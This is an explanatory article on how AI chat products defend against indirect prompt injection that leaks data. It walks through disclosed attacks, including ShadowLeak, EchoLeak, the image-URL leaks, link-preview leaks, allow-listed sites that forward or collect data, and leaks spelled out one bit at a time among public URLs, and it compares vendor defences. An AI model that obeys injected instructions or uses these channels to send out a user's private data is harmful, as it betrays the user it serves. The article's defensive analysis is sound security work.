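# Default security protections in AI chat products that process untrusted content

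## What does an AI chat product do with untrusted content, and what is a default protection?

AI chat products such as ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude let people type requests in ordinary language, and a large language model (LLM), a program that predicts text, writes the replies. In early systems, a conversation involved only one user and one model. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* points out that conversations may now also include content from many other sources, including the internet. A product may read web pages, emails, calendar entries and shared files on the user's behalf, and strangers can write all of these. Such material is called untrusted content, which means any text, image or file that reaches the model and that someone other than the user or the vendor could have written.

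An outsider can plant instructions in untrusted content, and a model that follows them may pass on the user's private data or act in the user's name. Vendors therefore add restrictions around the model. A default protection is a restriction that applies from the day the product ships, unless a user, administrator or developer changes it. Other restrictions apply only if somebody finds the setting and turns it on.

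### One email, from inbox to summary

Take a harmless made-up case. Ruth runs a bakery, and she asks her assistant to summarise this morning's email from her flour supplier.

Before the model receives anything, ordinary software collects the vendor's standing instructions (the system prompt), the conversation so far and Ruth's new request. It then fetches the email through a connector, a link that lets the assistant read or act in another service, and joins all the pieces into a single input. In *How Microsoft defends against indirect prompt injection attacks* (2025), Microsoft describes this step as plain concatenation of the outside text with the user's instruction.

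The model then produces more text, which includes the summary and may include a tool call. A tool call is a request, in an agreed format, for the surrounding software to do something, such as search the mailbox for the supplier's last price list. The model cannot open a mailbox or a web page itself. It affects the world only through other software that acts on what it writes.

That software can display the output, turning formatting marks into headings, links and images on a web page. It can also fetch a web address or call a tool that reads or changes something, such as one that puts the delivery date in Ruth's calendar. The software adds the result of a fetch or tool call to the input as text, and the model writes again. A long task can repeat this loop many times, and any round may bring in more untrusted content.

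### Why the model cannot tell whose instructions are whose

Suppose the supplier's email contains the delivery dates and an instruction addressed to the assistant. Ruth may never see the instruction, because a sender can include text that is invisible on screen but that the software still passes to the model. If the model follows the instruction as if Ruth had written it, this is called a prompt injection.

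Prompt injection can be direct or indirect. In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user, who types something meant to override the vendor's instructions. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker writes something that the product later reads while working for somebody else. David C, technical director for platforms research at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives a mild hypothetical example in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025). A job candidate hides a line in his CV telling the recruiter's CV-scoring system to approve him. Singh, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting from Injection to Interaction*, rate the indirect form as the greater risk because it can arrive through any outside source that the product reads. It is also the form that default protections have to deal with, because its victim has done nothing unusual. In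 discussions of default protections, "prompt injection" on its own means the indirect form.

Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Programmers stopped this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the data to the database separately so that it never runs the data as a command. David C argues that no such fix exists for an LLM, because the model doesn't distinguish commands from data and only predicts what comes next in a run of text. He thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fully eliminate prompt injection the way parameterised queries eliminated SQL injection.

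Vendors' software wraps each piece of the input in a role tag that marks it as system prompt, user message or tool output, and vendors train models to rank instructions by the trust each tag deserves. OpenAI found that training models on properly designed tasks that teach this ranking made them more robust to injections in tool outputs, but the model seems to respond to more than the tag.

*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) tested whether models rely on role tags to identify where text comes from. It used probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, and trained them on identical passages under different role tags so that they could learn only the effect of the tag. The models were then given text that sounded like a user but carried a tool-output tag. In three of the models, the probes put the chance of "user" between 79% and 88%,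 when it should have been near zero if the tag determined the role. The style of the text, which an attacker controls, outweighed the vendor's tag. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, attacks succeeded 2% of the time where the probes showed the least role confusion and 70% where they showed the most.

These measurements come from particular models, and a later model could do better. However, *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) proves that perfect prevention is impossible for models that turn instructions and data into vectors in one shared space and have nothing that enforces a separation between them. Better wording or more training alone therefore can't guarantee protection in these models. The proof doesn't cover models built differently or rules that software enforces outside the model. Computers also keep programs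 and data in one memory, and engineers contained the resulting attacks with a combination of hardware, operating-system and language measures. A survey from the same month, *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026), likewise concludes that delimiters, role labels and warnings are useful engineering but not a "hard security boundary".

An email could cause harm even if the model ignored every instruction in it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) notes that hostile data can still corrupt an agent's actions, for example by ending up as a value in a tool call. If the supplier's email gives a false delivery date, the wrong date goes into Ruth's calendar, although the email contains no injected instructions.

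### What the browser contributes

David C prefers to describe the LLM as a confusable deputy. In security, a confused deputy is a program tricked into using its authority for someone who lacks that authority. Browser security is relevant here because many chat products run in web browsers, which have had this weakness for decades.

When Ruth logs in to a site, the site gives her browser a cookie, a short piece of text that identifies her session. The browser automatically attaches the cookie to later requests to that site. As PortSwigger's *Same-origin policy (SOP)* explains, it can do so even when a page on another site caused the request, though a site can restrict this. A page may also show images from other sites, which the browser fetches as the page loads, without a click. A web address can carry data in the part after the question mark, which MDN's *URI query* describes. That part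 holds whatever text was put there by whoever wrote the address, and the receiving server reads it.

Together, the last two make an image a way to send a message. If a model's reply includes an image whose address contains text from Ruth's mailbox, her browser sends that text to the image's server when it requests the image. This is data exfiltration, the transfer of a user's private data to an outsider. W3C's *Same Origin Policy* explains that browsers broadly let one site send information to another but not read information back, because a ban on sending would also ban links, without which there would be no web.

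The same freedom makes cross-site request forgery (CSRF) possible. In a CSRF attack, another website causes the user's browser to send a request with the user's login to a service, which accepts the request as the user's own. MDN's *Cross-site request forgery (CSRF)* gives the example of a bank customer who visits a hostile page. The browser submits a transfer request with the customer's cookie, and the bank treats it as legitimate. An assistant that accepts commands through web requests can be vulnerable to the same attack.

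A Content Security Policy (CSP) is a rule sent with a web page that limits which sites the browser may load images, scripts and other content from. A vendor can use one, for instance, to limit images in chat replies to those on its own servers. W3C's *Content Security Policy Level 3* (2026) recommends CSP as a second layer of defence behind careful checking of input and output. No reliable first layer exists for prompt injection, so a chat product has to rely on CSP more than an ordinary website does.

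### Three conditions for theft

Microsoft notes that all text in a model's input is there to influence the output, and that an injection becomes a vulnerability only when it has a security impact. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025), Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection" in 2022, lists three requirements for data theft: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate outward. An attacker can trick an assistant that combines all three into fetching the data and sending it out.

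Theft requires all three of these, so removing any one prevents it. Without private data, the hijacked assistant has nothing of Ruth's to steal. Without untrusted content, the attacker cannot give it instructions. Without an outward channel, the model may well gather Ruth's invoices and write them into its reply, but only Ruth reads the reply.

In practice the choice is narrower. Ruth's mailbox is both private data and untrusted content, since anybody can email her, and an assistant can't summarise it without reading it. That leaves only the outward channel to restrict. Willison's record of past cases is consistent with this. He lists seventeen, from ChatGPT in April 2023 to Microsoft 365 Copilot in June 2025, and says that vendors promptly fixed almost all of them, usually by locking down the route out, which left the model as easy to trick as before but made tricking it less useful to an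 attacker.

The argument is sound, but it depends on the channel being shut, and channels are easy to overlook. Any tool that can make a web request can serve as a channel, and so can a link that the user might click. Microsoft mentions an extreme case where an outsider learns a single bit by observing whether the assistant called a certain tool. Users also reopen channels themselves by combining tools, and a vendor's defaults can do little about that. Willison's example is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for plugging outside tools into an assistant. One MCP tool for the code-hosting site GitHub could read public reports that any stranger may file, read private code, and publish changes, so it met all three conditions by itself.

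The trifecta also doesn't cover harm other than theft. An assistant with no way to send data out could still delete Ruth's mail. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) uses two broader terms from conventional security engineering. An attacker needs a source, which is a way to influence the system, and a sink, which is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. Sending data to a third party is one sink, and following a link or using a tool can be others. As with the trifecta, the remedy is to accept that the source will stay open and put the controls on the sink.

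### Defences that usually work and rules that always apply

Those controls can be probabilistic or deterministic. Microsoft defines a probabilistic defence as one that makes an attack less likely but may miss some instances of it. Examples include classifiers that scan incoming text for injections, model training, and system prompts that tell the model to ignore orders in documents. Microsoft defines a deterministic defence as one that guarantees a particular attack will fail, even though the model is unpredictable. An example is a CSP that blocks images from unknown servers, because ordinary software enforces it regardless of what the model outputs.

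Willison harshly criticizes products that advertise a 95% catch rate, which he calls a failing grade in web security. If a filter stops 95% of malicious emails and its misses are independent, an attacker who sends twenty different emails has about a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of getting at least one through. Real misses are not independent, and a filter that has seen the first attempts may improve. But the attacker can choose the wording, and David C warns that there are endless ways to rephrase an attack.

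Deterministic restrictions have limits. Each one guarantees protection only for the route it covers. An allow-list, which names the only destinations or actions that the software permits, will still let data out if it includes a destination that an attacker can use. Such rules can also block harmless content, as when a ban on outside images stops ordinary photographs. Microsoft adds that nobody yet knows how to detect an injection deterministically. The available guarantees therefore apply only to an injection's consequences, which is why Microsoft says it designs its systems on the assumption that some injections will succeed.

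Microsoft, OpenAI and David C all take this position. OpenAI compares the assistant to a customer-service worker whom some callers will certainly lie to. The company trains the worker but also uses software to cap refunds. David C repeats a rule from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista, which says that a model processing someone's text should have its privileges cut to those of that person. While Ruth's assistant reads a stranger's email, it should lose access to any tool that Ruth would not give the stranger. All three still keep the probabilistic layers. Microsoft's *Defend against indirect prompt injection attacks* tells developers to combine the two approaches, and lists the drawbacks as delay, complexity and the occasional legitimate action that a detector blocks by mistake.

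An approval prompt, which asks for the user's consent before the assistant acts, does not fit neatly into either group, because software can guarantee that the prompt appears but not that the user reads it.

### Defaults, and how rarely people change them

A protection of either kind can be opt-out, meaning it is on until someone turns it off, or opt-in, meaning it is off until someone turns it on. Users cannot change some defaults. In a company, an administrator often controls the setting, and in a product built on another firm's model, a developer may control it.

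Opt-in and opt-out protections offer the same choice but can lead to very different levels of use. The best measured evidence for this comes from login security. Multifactor authentication asks for a second proof of identity besides the password, such as a code on a phone. Microsoft reported in a November 2023 post on its Entra login service that 0.7% of monthly active users in organisations used it in 2017, when it was optional. Microsoft made it free for all customers in 2018, and a year later the figure was 1.8%. In 2019 the company switched it on by default for new tenants (organisations' accounts), and more than 80% of them left it on. Microsoft began extending the default to existing tenants in 2022, and more than 94% kept it. By late 2023, overall use had passed 37%.

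An earlier account, *Introducing security defaults* (Weinert, 2020), gives a different starting figure: on the most optimistic measure, about 9% of organisational users ever encountered a multifactor login. By either figure, the great majority went without it while it was optional, despite what Weinert describes as marketing, tweeting and shouting from the rooftops. He explains that small businesses want their email working by the shortest path and "won't configure security settings until they've been hacked". The default went to the first 60,000 or so new tenants, and another 5,000 chose it. Only a few hundred of all these tenants opted out, most of them to use Microsoft's more detailed controls.

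These are Microsoft's internal figures, and some overstate the default's effect. The existing tenants in the later rollout were often small customers who had never changed their security settings, so one would expect most of them to leave the settings alone afterwards, as 94% did. The pandemic also increased multifactor logins in the same years. Microsoft reports 80% fewer compromises among tenants with the default than among those without, but the two groups may have differed in other ways. The default still seems to account for a large part of the rise in overall use from 1.8% to 37%, since Microsoft attributes more than half of all multifactor use on the service in late 2023 to it. However, up to a fifth of new tenants turned the protection off, and more would presumably turn off a restriction that disrupted more of their daily work.

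Chat products offer a looser parallel from outside security. Until August 2025, ChatGPT users who wanted a slower, more careful "reasoning" model had to pick it from a menu. With GPT-5, a router began choosing between a quick model and a reasoning model for them, as OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* describes. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the share of free users who used a reasoning model on a given day rose from under 1% to 7%, and the share of subscribers to the paid Plus plan from 7% to 24% (quoted in Willison, 2025). Willison took the numbers as a sign of how few people had ever used the menu. A new model arrived at the same time, so the rise cannot be credited entirely to the router. But if 93% of paying customers did not, on a typical day, open a menu to get better answers, it seems unlikely that many will look for a setting that restricts their assistant to stop an attack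 they have never heard of.

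## How do displayed replies and fetched links leak data, and what is blocked by default?

A hijacked model can leak private data by adding it to a web address on an outsider's server. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) points out that websites commonly log the addresses people request, so once any program requests that address, the outsider can read the data in the server's log.

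Several programs can make that request. The user's browser makes it when it loads an image or the user clicks a link. The vendor's servers make it when the assistant opens a web page. A messaging app can make it when it previews a link the assistant has posted in a chat. A protection works only if it controls the program that makes the request, so a vendor that has secured requests from one of these programs may not have secured requests from the others.

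### Images and links in the user's browser

Suppose a stranger's email contains a prompt injection and Ruth's assistant follows it. The reply looks like an ordinary summary but includes an image whose address ends with her business account balance. The model writes the image in Markdown, the notation many chat products use to format replies, and Ruth's browser requests that address as soon as the reply appears. This is a zero-click leak, which requires nothing from the victim beyond normal use of the assistant.

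If the reply contains a link instead, nothing leaves until Ruth clicks on it. That makes it a one-click leak.

A vendor can stop the image by having the chat page drop it when converting the reply, or by using a CSP to block the browser from loading images from unknown sites. Neither measure stops Ruth from following a link, because that opens a new page and loads nothing into the current one, so links need a separate control. In 2024, security researcher Johann Rehberger's blog, Embrace The Red, described one in Google Colab, a website for writing and running code. Colab routed clickable links through a Google address that can show a confirmation page before the browser moves on.

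### Pages that the vendor's servers open

When Ruth asks her assistant to read a web page, the request usually comes from the vendor's data centre, and her browser only displays the result. A CSP on the chat page has no effect on this request, because browsers enforce CSPs and Ruth's browser doesn't send the request.

*ShadowLeak* (2025), by the security company Radware, demonstrated the difference with ChatGPT's Deep Research, an agent that writes long reports using the web and, if connected, the user's mailbox. Radware sent an email with instructions hidden in its formatting. When the recipient asked Deep Research to summarise the day's email, the agent collected personal details from other messages and requested an address on Radware's server with those details attached. The recipient did not have to open the email.

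The request left from OpenAI's servers, so the victim's employer could not inspect it. Radware stresses that even a strict allow-list on the employer's network would not have stopped the leak, because no private data crossed that network. The attack worked about half the time in its simplest form, and more often when the email presented the request as urgent compliance work. OpenAI describes what appears to be the same email and also reports a 50% success rate.

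According to The Record's *OpenAI fixes zero-click ShadowLeak vulnerability affecting ChatGPT Deep Research agent*, Radware reported the flaw on 18 June 2025. OpenAI said by early August that it had fixed the flaw, and marked the report as resolved on 3 September. Radware had seen no sign of real attacks using it. Its researchers demonstrated the leak with Gmail but said the technique would work through other connectors, including Google Drive, Dropbox and SharePoint.

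OpenAI fixed the flaw, and it can check the requests its own agent makes. Radware writes that the lack of any click made the flaw "impossible to prevent", which is a fair description of the customer's position but not of OpenAI's.

Google's Gemini had a similar gap. *The Trifecta*, a report by Tenable, another security company, found that Google had heavily restricted what Gemini could display. For instance, Gemini's links passed through a Google address, and the product cut suspicious replies short. Tenable thought these display controls were good, so it looked for a leak through Gemini's tools instead. Tenable's *Gemini Browsing Tool* reports that the browsing tool could send a user's saved information and location to an outside server without asking for confirmation. Google's protections against image and Markdown leaks did not apply to that tool. Google has since closed the leak.

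### Previews in messaging apps

Some people use an assistant through Slack, Discord or Telegram. When someone posts a link, these apps may request the page to show a title and thumbnail, which is called a link preview, or unfurling. Willison (2024) explained in *The dangers of AI agents unfurling hyperlinks* that a chatbot compromised by prompt injection can post a link with private data in the address, and the app then sends that data to the attacker's server when it builds the preview.

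A link preview turns a one-click leak into a zero-click leak. The messaging app's software requests the link as it would any other posted in the chat, and the company that runs it may have had no part in building the assistant. The assistant vendor's CSP and the rules on its fetch tool don't cover that request. The developer who connects the assistant to the messaging app can prevent the preview if the app allows it. For example, Willison, citing Rehberger, notes that an app posting to Slack can turn off previews of its links.

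The default setting is often unsafe. PromptArmor's *Data Exfil from Agents in Messaging Apps* examined OpenClaw, an AI agent that people can talk to through messaging apps, and found that its standard Telegram configuration allowed the link previews that leaked data. One line in a configuration file turns them off. When PromptArmor repeated its test with previews disabled, the data no longer reached the test server, though clicking the link would still have sent it.

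PromptArmor suspects that many other combinations of agent and app have the same problem, and set up a public website where people can test their own. It asks messaging companies to let developers turn off link previews for a single chat or channel, so that a team could keep them in its ordinary conversations. Without that setting, previews have to be on or off for everyone.

### Why reading the reply is not enough

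When the vendor's server makes the request, the user may have no way to notice a leak. *Silent Egress* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) measured how often the visible reply gives any sign of one. The researchers, who work at eBay, built a test agent around qwen2.5:7b, a small open model they ran themselves.

In every test, the user asked the agent to summarise a web page. The agent's software automatically fetched the page and put its title, description and text into the model's input, next to a made-up secret. The page contained an instruction to send the secret to a server that the researchers controlled, which recorded every request. They placed the instruction in the title, the hidden description, the body or the text of a link. The agent reached the page either directly or through redirects, where one address forwards the visitor to another. The instruction asked for the secret either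 whole or in four pieces. The researchers ran each of the 16 combinations 30 times.

The server received at least one leaking request in 423 of the 480 runs (88%, though the abstract gives a probability of about 0.89). It received none in another 120 runs with harmless pages. In 95% of the successful attacks, the agent's final reply was harmless, so checking only the reply would have missed them.

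Splitting the secret made the attack less reliable but harder to detect. The per-combination results work out to a 99% success rate when the page's instructions were to send the whole secret and 77% when they were to send it in pieces. The share of runs whose first request counted as carrying sensitive data fell from 97% to 26%. A filter that searches each request for a complete password would therefore miss some leaks split across several requests.

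Lan and colleagues then took the simplest version of the attack, which had succeeded every time, and added one defence at a time, with 30 runs for each:

| Defence | Runs in which the model tried to leak | Runs in which data left |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| System prompt telling the model to ignore instructions in web content | 67% | 67% |
| Tags marking web content as untrusted | 100% | 100% |
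| Both of these | 57% | 57% |
| Allow-list of domains | 100% | 0% |

With the allow-list, the model was as easy to trick as before, but the software blocked the request. This is what we would expect from section one's distinction between probabilistic and deterministic defences.

No leaks occurred with two filters that searched outgoing addresses for secrets either, but those results are hard to interpret. The model attempted a leak in only 23% of runs with one filter and in none with the other, yet a filter that acts after the model makes a request shouldn't change how often the model attempts a leak.

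The 88% is weak evidence about commercial products because the researchers deliberately favoured the attacker: they chose a small model, gave it almost no system prompt and put the secret in plain view. They argue that stronger models could do worse because they follow instructions more reliably. OpenAI, however, says that most attacks of this kind on ChatGPT that it knows of fail because its safety training leads the model to refuse. The eBay team did not test any commercial product, so its experiment can't resolve this disagreement. The experiment was also an easy test of the allow-list, since the attacker's domain was plainly not on it.

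The result about the reply seems more likely to apply elsewhere. A request and a reply are separate outputs, so a request can leak data without the reply mentioning it. ShadowLeak showed the same pattern in a commercial product.

### The first fixes, 2023–2024

The earliest fixes dealt with images, which were the most obvious zero-click route. Within about fifteen months, four vendors had tried three different approaches.

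Microsoft used a CSP to protect Bing Chat. Rehberger reported in April 2023 that text on a web page, even a comment or an advertisement, could make Bing Chat leak other information from the page through an image. Embrace The Red's *Bing Chat* says Microsoft told him on 15 June that it had fixed the problem, although his later post dates the CSP to May. His old tests no longer worked, and he found that Bing Chat's own page now allowed images from only four of Microsoft's Bing addresses, which it needed to show pictures it had created for users. He credited the CSP with at least part of the fix, since Microsoft may have changed other things he couldn't see.

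Embrace The Red's *Anthropic Claude Data Exfiltration Vulnerability Fixed* describes a flaw in which an uploaded file could make Claude put the conversation so far into an image address. Rehberger reported it on 12 July 2023, and Anthropic closed the report two weeks later. After the fix, Claude no longer loaded such images automatically but displayed a "Show Image" button, and a user who clicks it still sends the data. Rehberger called the fix imperfect, though he agreed that it stopped the automatic leak.

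OpenAI was slower. Rehberger reported the flaw in ChatGPT in April 2023 and was still demonstrating it to audiences that December, when OpenAI introduced a check. According to Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability*, the ChatGPT page sent an image's address to an OpenAI server before displaying the image, and left the image out if the server flagged the address as unsafe.

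This check was a partial fix. It sometimes approved images from arbitrary sites, and OpenAI did not publish the criteria. Rehberger tried 36 nearly identical addresses, one for each letter and digit, and ChatGPT loaded nine of them, so small amounts of data could still leak. He couldn't tell why some passed and others failed. Each version of ChatGPT also needed its own code to request the check, and the iPhone app lacked it. He recommended running the check on OpenAI's servers, where one fix would cover every app, and capping the number of images in a reply.

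GitHub Copilot Chat, a coding assistant, could read a programmer's private code alongside code written by strangers, and it displayed images from anywhere. In June 2024 GitHub blocked images from untrusted domains, an approach similar to Microsoft's. Willison, in *GitHub Copilot Chat*, called the flaw "yet another example of the same vulnerability" and listed five earlier products that had it: ChatGPT, Google Bard, Writer.com, Amazon Q and Google NotebookLM.

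By then the image leak was well known and had a simple fix, but each company had to discover or accept the problem separately. A vendor could do everything in this list and still be vulnerable to ShadowLeak.

### Removing external images: Gemini

Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) describes a sanitizer, software that cleans a reply before the user sees it. The sanitizer does not display images with external URLs, so the browser never tries to load them. Checkmarx, a security company that had demonstrated a zero-click image leak in Microsoft's Copilot Chat, credits this sanitizer with preventing the same attack in Gemini.

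The guarantee is strong as long as the sanitizer recognises every external image. Nobody has to judge whether an address looks suspicious, because no external image loads. The drawback is that users can't see harmless external images either.

Gemini treats links less strictly. Google checks them against Safe Browsing, its service for identifying dangerous websites, and replaces any it considers unsafe with a notice that it has removed a suspicious link. Such a service can recognise a site that has already attracted attention, but an attacker can set up a new one, and the private data in the address may look like any other text. If the check misses the link and Ruth clicks it, the attacker receives her data.

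Neither measure governs a page that Gemini's servers open, which is how Tenable's leak got past them.

### Lists of permitted sites

With a domain allow-list, the software takes the domain, such as example.com, from the requested address and looks for it on the list. It allows the request if the domain is listed, whatever the rest of the address contains, and refuses it otherwise.

When a CSP restricts images, the browser never requests one directly from a site that isn't on the list. The vendor's servers can enforce the same rule for a fetch tool. This rule would have stopped the leaks to Rehberger's and Radware's own servers.

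A list of permitted sites does not control what happens to data once it reaches one of them. OpenAI says it did not rely on such lists partly because many legitimate websites redirect visitors elsewhere, so data sent to a trusted domain can end up on an attacker's server if the software checks only the first address. Lan and colleagues add that an attacker may have taken over a legitimate site. A permitted site may also let anyone collect data through it. Willison (2026) reports that the email assistant Superhuman leaked messages this way because its CSP allowed a Google domain that also hosts Google Forms.

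A longer list of domains carries more risk because each added site might forward or store data. A vendor that displays only its own generated images can manage with a handful of domains, as Bing Chat did, but an assistant that researches questions on the open web would need an enormous list. OpenAI also worries that a strict list would cause frequent false alarms.

### Addresses that were already public: OpenAI's Safe Url

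OpenAI's current method checks the complete address. OpenAI reasons that an address that already existed on the public web, independently of any conversation, is unlikely to contain the current ChatGPT user's private data.

OpenAI uses a crawler, a program that visits public web pages and records the addresses it finds. The crawler has no access to users' conversations or accounts. Before ChatGPT automatically requests an address to open an article or show an image, the software checks whether the crawler has recorded that exact address. If it has, the request goes ahead. If not, the software either tells the model to try another site or warns the user that OpenAI has not verified the link, which may contain information from the conversation. The user can then decide whether to open it.

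In Ruth's case, the crawler may have recorded the front page of the attacker's website. It will not have recorded the same address with her account balance added to the end, because nobody had written that address before the model did. The software can therefore refuse the request without knowing that the number is a bank balance or that the site is hostile. Redirects are also less of a problem, because a recorded address contains none of Ruth's data to forward.

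OpenAI calls the system Safe Url. It also uses it when ChatGPT moves between pages or handles bookmarks in Atlas, OpenAI's web browser, and when Deep Research searches or opens pages. In Canvas and ChatGPT Apps, ChatGPT can build and use small programs that might make their own requests, so OpenAI instead runs these in a sandbox, a closed-off environment that can detect unexpected communication and ask the user for consent.

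OpenAI claims only that the check should keep the agent from quietly leaking a user's data through the web address itself. A page that passes can still be false, manipulative or full of injected instructions. The user can also open an unverified link despite the warning, which sends any data in its address.

Rehberger's reports had pushed OpenAI to act. In Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, he calls the change a significant improvement and praises OpenAI for publishing a paper on it. OpenAI had kept the criteria secret since December 2023, when he guessed that ChatGPT might be consulting Bing's search index. He had found ways around the early version of the check and presented some at a security conference in 2024. He says OpenAI tightened the check around August 2025, and he believes it also accepts any address the user has typed into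 the conversation.

His main objection, which OpenAI's paper also acknowledges, is that a choice between public addresses can carry information. Suppose an attacker's instructions assign a meaning to each of several addresses that the crawler has already recorded. None of them contains private data, but whoever runs the server that receives the request can infer something from which address the model opened. With *N* addresses, one request can reveal at most log₂ *N* bits. For 36 addresses that is about five bits, enough for one letter or digit, and Rehberger notes that an attacker could use thousands of addresses.

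This is much slower than putting a whole email into one address, and the model has to follow a more complicated instruction. Lan and colleagues found that a small model failed more often when it had to send data in pieces, though their test was different. Slowness doesn't protect some secrets, such as whether a company is about to be sold, because they can be sent as a single bit.

Rehberger proposes two additions. OpenAI could keep a copy of each page for a few minutes and reuse it if the model requests the same address again, so that the outside server sees only one request. Or it could prevent the agent from opening the same address twice in a session. Either would make it harder to spell out a message, because most messages repeat letters. He concedes that a limited leak would remain, and he had not tested whether OpenAI already does something similar. Both additions would also interfere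 when an agent has good reason to reload a page, such as to see whether a price has changed.

His last concern is that OpenAI may not apply the check everywhere, because a developer who builds a new feature may not know it exists. The earlier version, for example, was missing from ChatGPT's Mac and iPhone apps for a time.

### Addresses the model did not write: Claude's fetch tool

Anthropic instead checks whether the address was already in the conversation. Its *Web fetch tool* documents a tool that developers can add to products built on Claude to let it read web pages and PDF files. Anthropic's servers make the requests. The main rule is that Claude may not compose addresses. Willison (2025) singled out this rule as particularly interesting when Anthropic launched the tool in September 2025.

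The software checks each address that Claude asks to open against the earlier conversation. It accepts addresses from a user's message, from the results of an earlier web search or fetch, and from client-side tools (tools the developer runs, such as a search of Ruth's mailbox). It refuses addresses that Claude generated itself or that come from Anthropic's own tools for running code. Without the second exclusion, Claude could write a program that assembles an address and prints it.

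If Claude adds Ruth's bank balance to an attacker's address, the tool won't open the resulting URL because it has never appeared in the conversation. Like Safe Url, the rule works without recognising private data or judging the site. It also needs no crawler, and it applies by default when a developer adds the tool.

The two methods will sometimes give different results. If a colleague sends Ruth an unlisted link to a shared document and she pastes it into the chat, Claude's tool can open it, although no crawler has visited it. A crawler-based check would have to make an exception for addresses that users type, as Rehberger believes OpenAI does. Claude also can't open a famous page from memory, even though any crawler would have visited it, because it first has to find the page through a search.

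Anthropic's rule accepts links from strangers, including those in the supplier's email or on any web page Claude has fetched. Such a link can't contain Ruth's bank balance unless its author knew it. But Claude still chooses which links to open, so Rehberger's point about choices applies here too. OpenAI at least requires that its crawler has already found the address on the public web.

Anthropic warns of "residual risk" and advises developers to use the tool only in trusted environments or with data that isn't sensitive. Developers can also turn the tool off, restrict it to chosen domains or limit how many pages it may open for each request. None of these limits applies by default. Anthropic has since added an optional setting that stops the tool from fetching addresses found only in the results of the developer's own tools. With that setting on, the tool could no longer fetch a link in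 the supplier's email just because the mailbox search had returned it.

The rule covers only what Claude fetches with this tool. If a developer's own chat page displays images from any site, an image address composed to carry data will still leak that data when the user's browser loads the image.

### One reply, three ways out

Suppose Ruth asks for a summary of her email, and one message contains a prompt injection. The model writes a reply containing an image and a link, and also sends the software a request to fetch a web page. All three URLs point to an attacker's new server, which isn't on any allow-list, and the model has added Ruth's account balance to each. The table shows what each control would do on its own.

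| Control | Image in the reply | Link in the reply | Request to fetch a page |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSP that allows only the vendor's own images | Stops it | No effect | No effect |
| "Show Image" button | Stops it unless Ruth clicks the button | No effect | No effect |
| Gemini's image sanitizer and link check | Stops it | Removes it only if Google considers the address unsafe | No effect |
| Link previews turned off in a messaging app | No effect | Stops the automatic preview, but a click still leaks the balance | No effect |
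| Domain allow-list on the fetch tool | No effect | No effect | Stops it |
| OpenAI's Safe Url | Stops automatic loading | Warns Ruth before the link opens | Stops it or asks Ruth first |
| Claude's rule against composed addresses | No effect | No effect | Stops it |

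## Why have default allow-lists and link checks still leaked data?

A domain allow-list reliably blocks requests to an attacker's own server, so researchers have looked for permitted sites that will pass the data on, or for requests that the list does not cover. They have found one or the other in products from Microsoft, Google, Anthropic, Salesforce and Superhuman. In most of these leaks, the software enforced the list as the vendor had written it.

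### Permitted sites that pass data on

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant built into Word, Outlook, Teams and other office programs. When an employee asks it a question, it searches her mailbox, files and chats and adds relevant material to the model's input. That material can include a stranger's email, even one she has never opened. In January 2025, researchers at the startup Aim Security found that such an email could make Copilot leak whatever else was in the input, a flaw they called EchoLeak.

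Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, explains how each of Copilot's protections against this failed. A classifier scanned incoming text for prompt injections, but it missed the email because the instructions read like a request to the human recipient. A filter removed outside links from replies, but it recognised only the most common Markdown syntax for links and images and missed an alternative with the same effect. Copilot also normally cites its sources, which might have led the victim to the email, but the injected instructions suppressed the citation.

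At first, the CSP stopped the browser from loading an image from an outside server. But Microsoft's list of permitted domains was long. The copy that Ravia published has 29 different entries, whereas Bing Chat's page permitted only four addresses after its 2023 fix. Eleven of the 29 cover every subdomain of a domain. One of these is sharepoint.com, where an attacker can set up a site as easily as any other Microsoft customer.

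The CSP's allow-list could prevent leaks only if requests to Microsoft's domains stayed within Microsoft. Aim's researchers searched the permitted domains for a service that would forward requests to an outside address. The first one they found, on SharePoint, worked only if the victim had accepted an invitation to the attacker's site, but they then found one on Teams without that condition. The browser requested an image from Teams, as the CSP allowed, and a Teams server forwarded the request to the outside server with the private data still in the address.

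The leak could include the conversation so far and any emails, files or Teams messages that Copilot had retrieved. As far as Ravia knows, no administrator setting could have prevented it. Microsoft took five months to fix the flaw, according to Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*. It attempted a fix in April but found more problems in May. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, date the full fix to May. Aim published its findings on 11 June. Microsoft told Goldman that the flaw had not affected any customers.

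Adir Gruss, Aim's cofounder, told Goldman that Microsoft's attempts to block such attacks failed "because AI is so unpredictable and the attack surface is so big". Unpredictability explains the classifier's failure better than it explains the other failures. The link filter missed a standard notation, and a web service forwarded requests for strangers. Both are ordinary software flaws that would remain even if the model were perfectly predictable.

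A permitted site can also leak data without forwarding it, if outsiders can collect data there. The email assistant Superhuman had a CSP that blocked unknown sites but allowed docs.google.com. PromptArmor's *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails* explains that this domain also hosts Google Forms, which anyone can use to collect responses. A form can record data included in a web address, so loading an image from such an address was enough to submit a victim's messages to the attacker's form. When a user asked for a summary of recent mail, one hostile email could expose dozens of others, including financial, legal and medical messages. On 12 January 2026, Willison praised Superhuman for treating the case as a high-priority incident and issuing a fix (*45 posts tagged “exfiltration-attacks”*).

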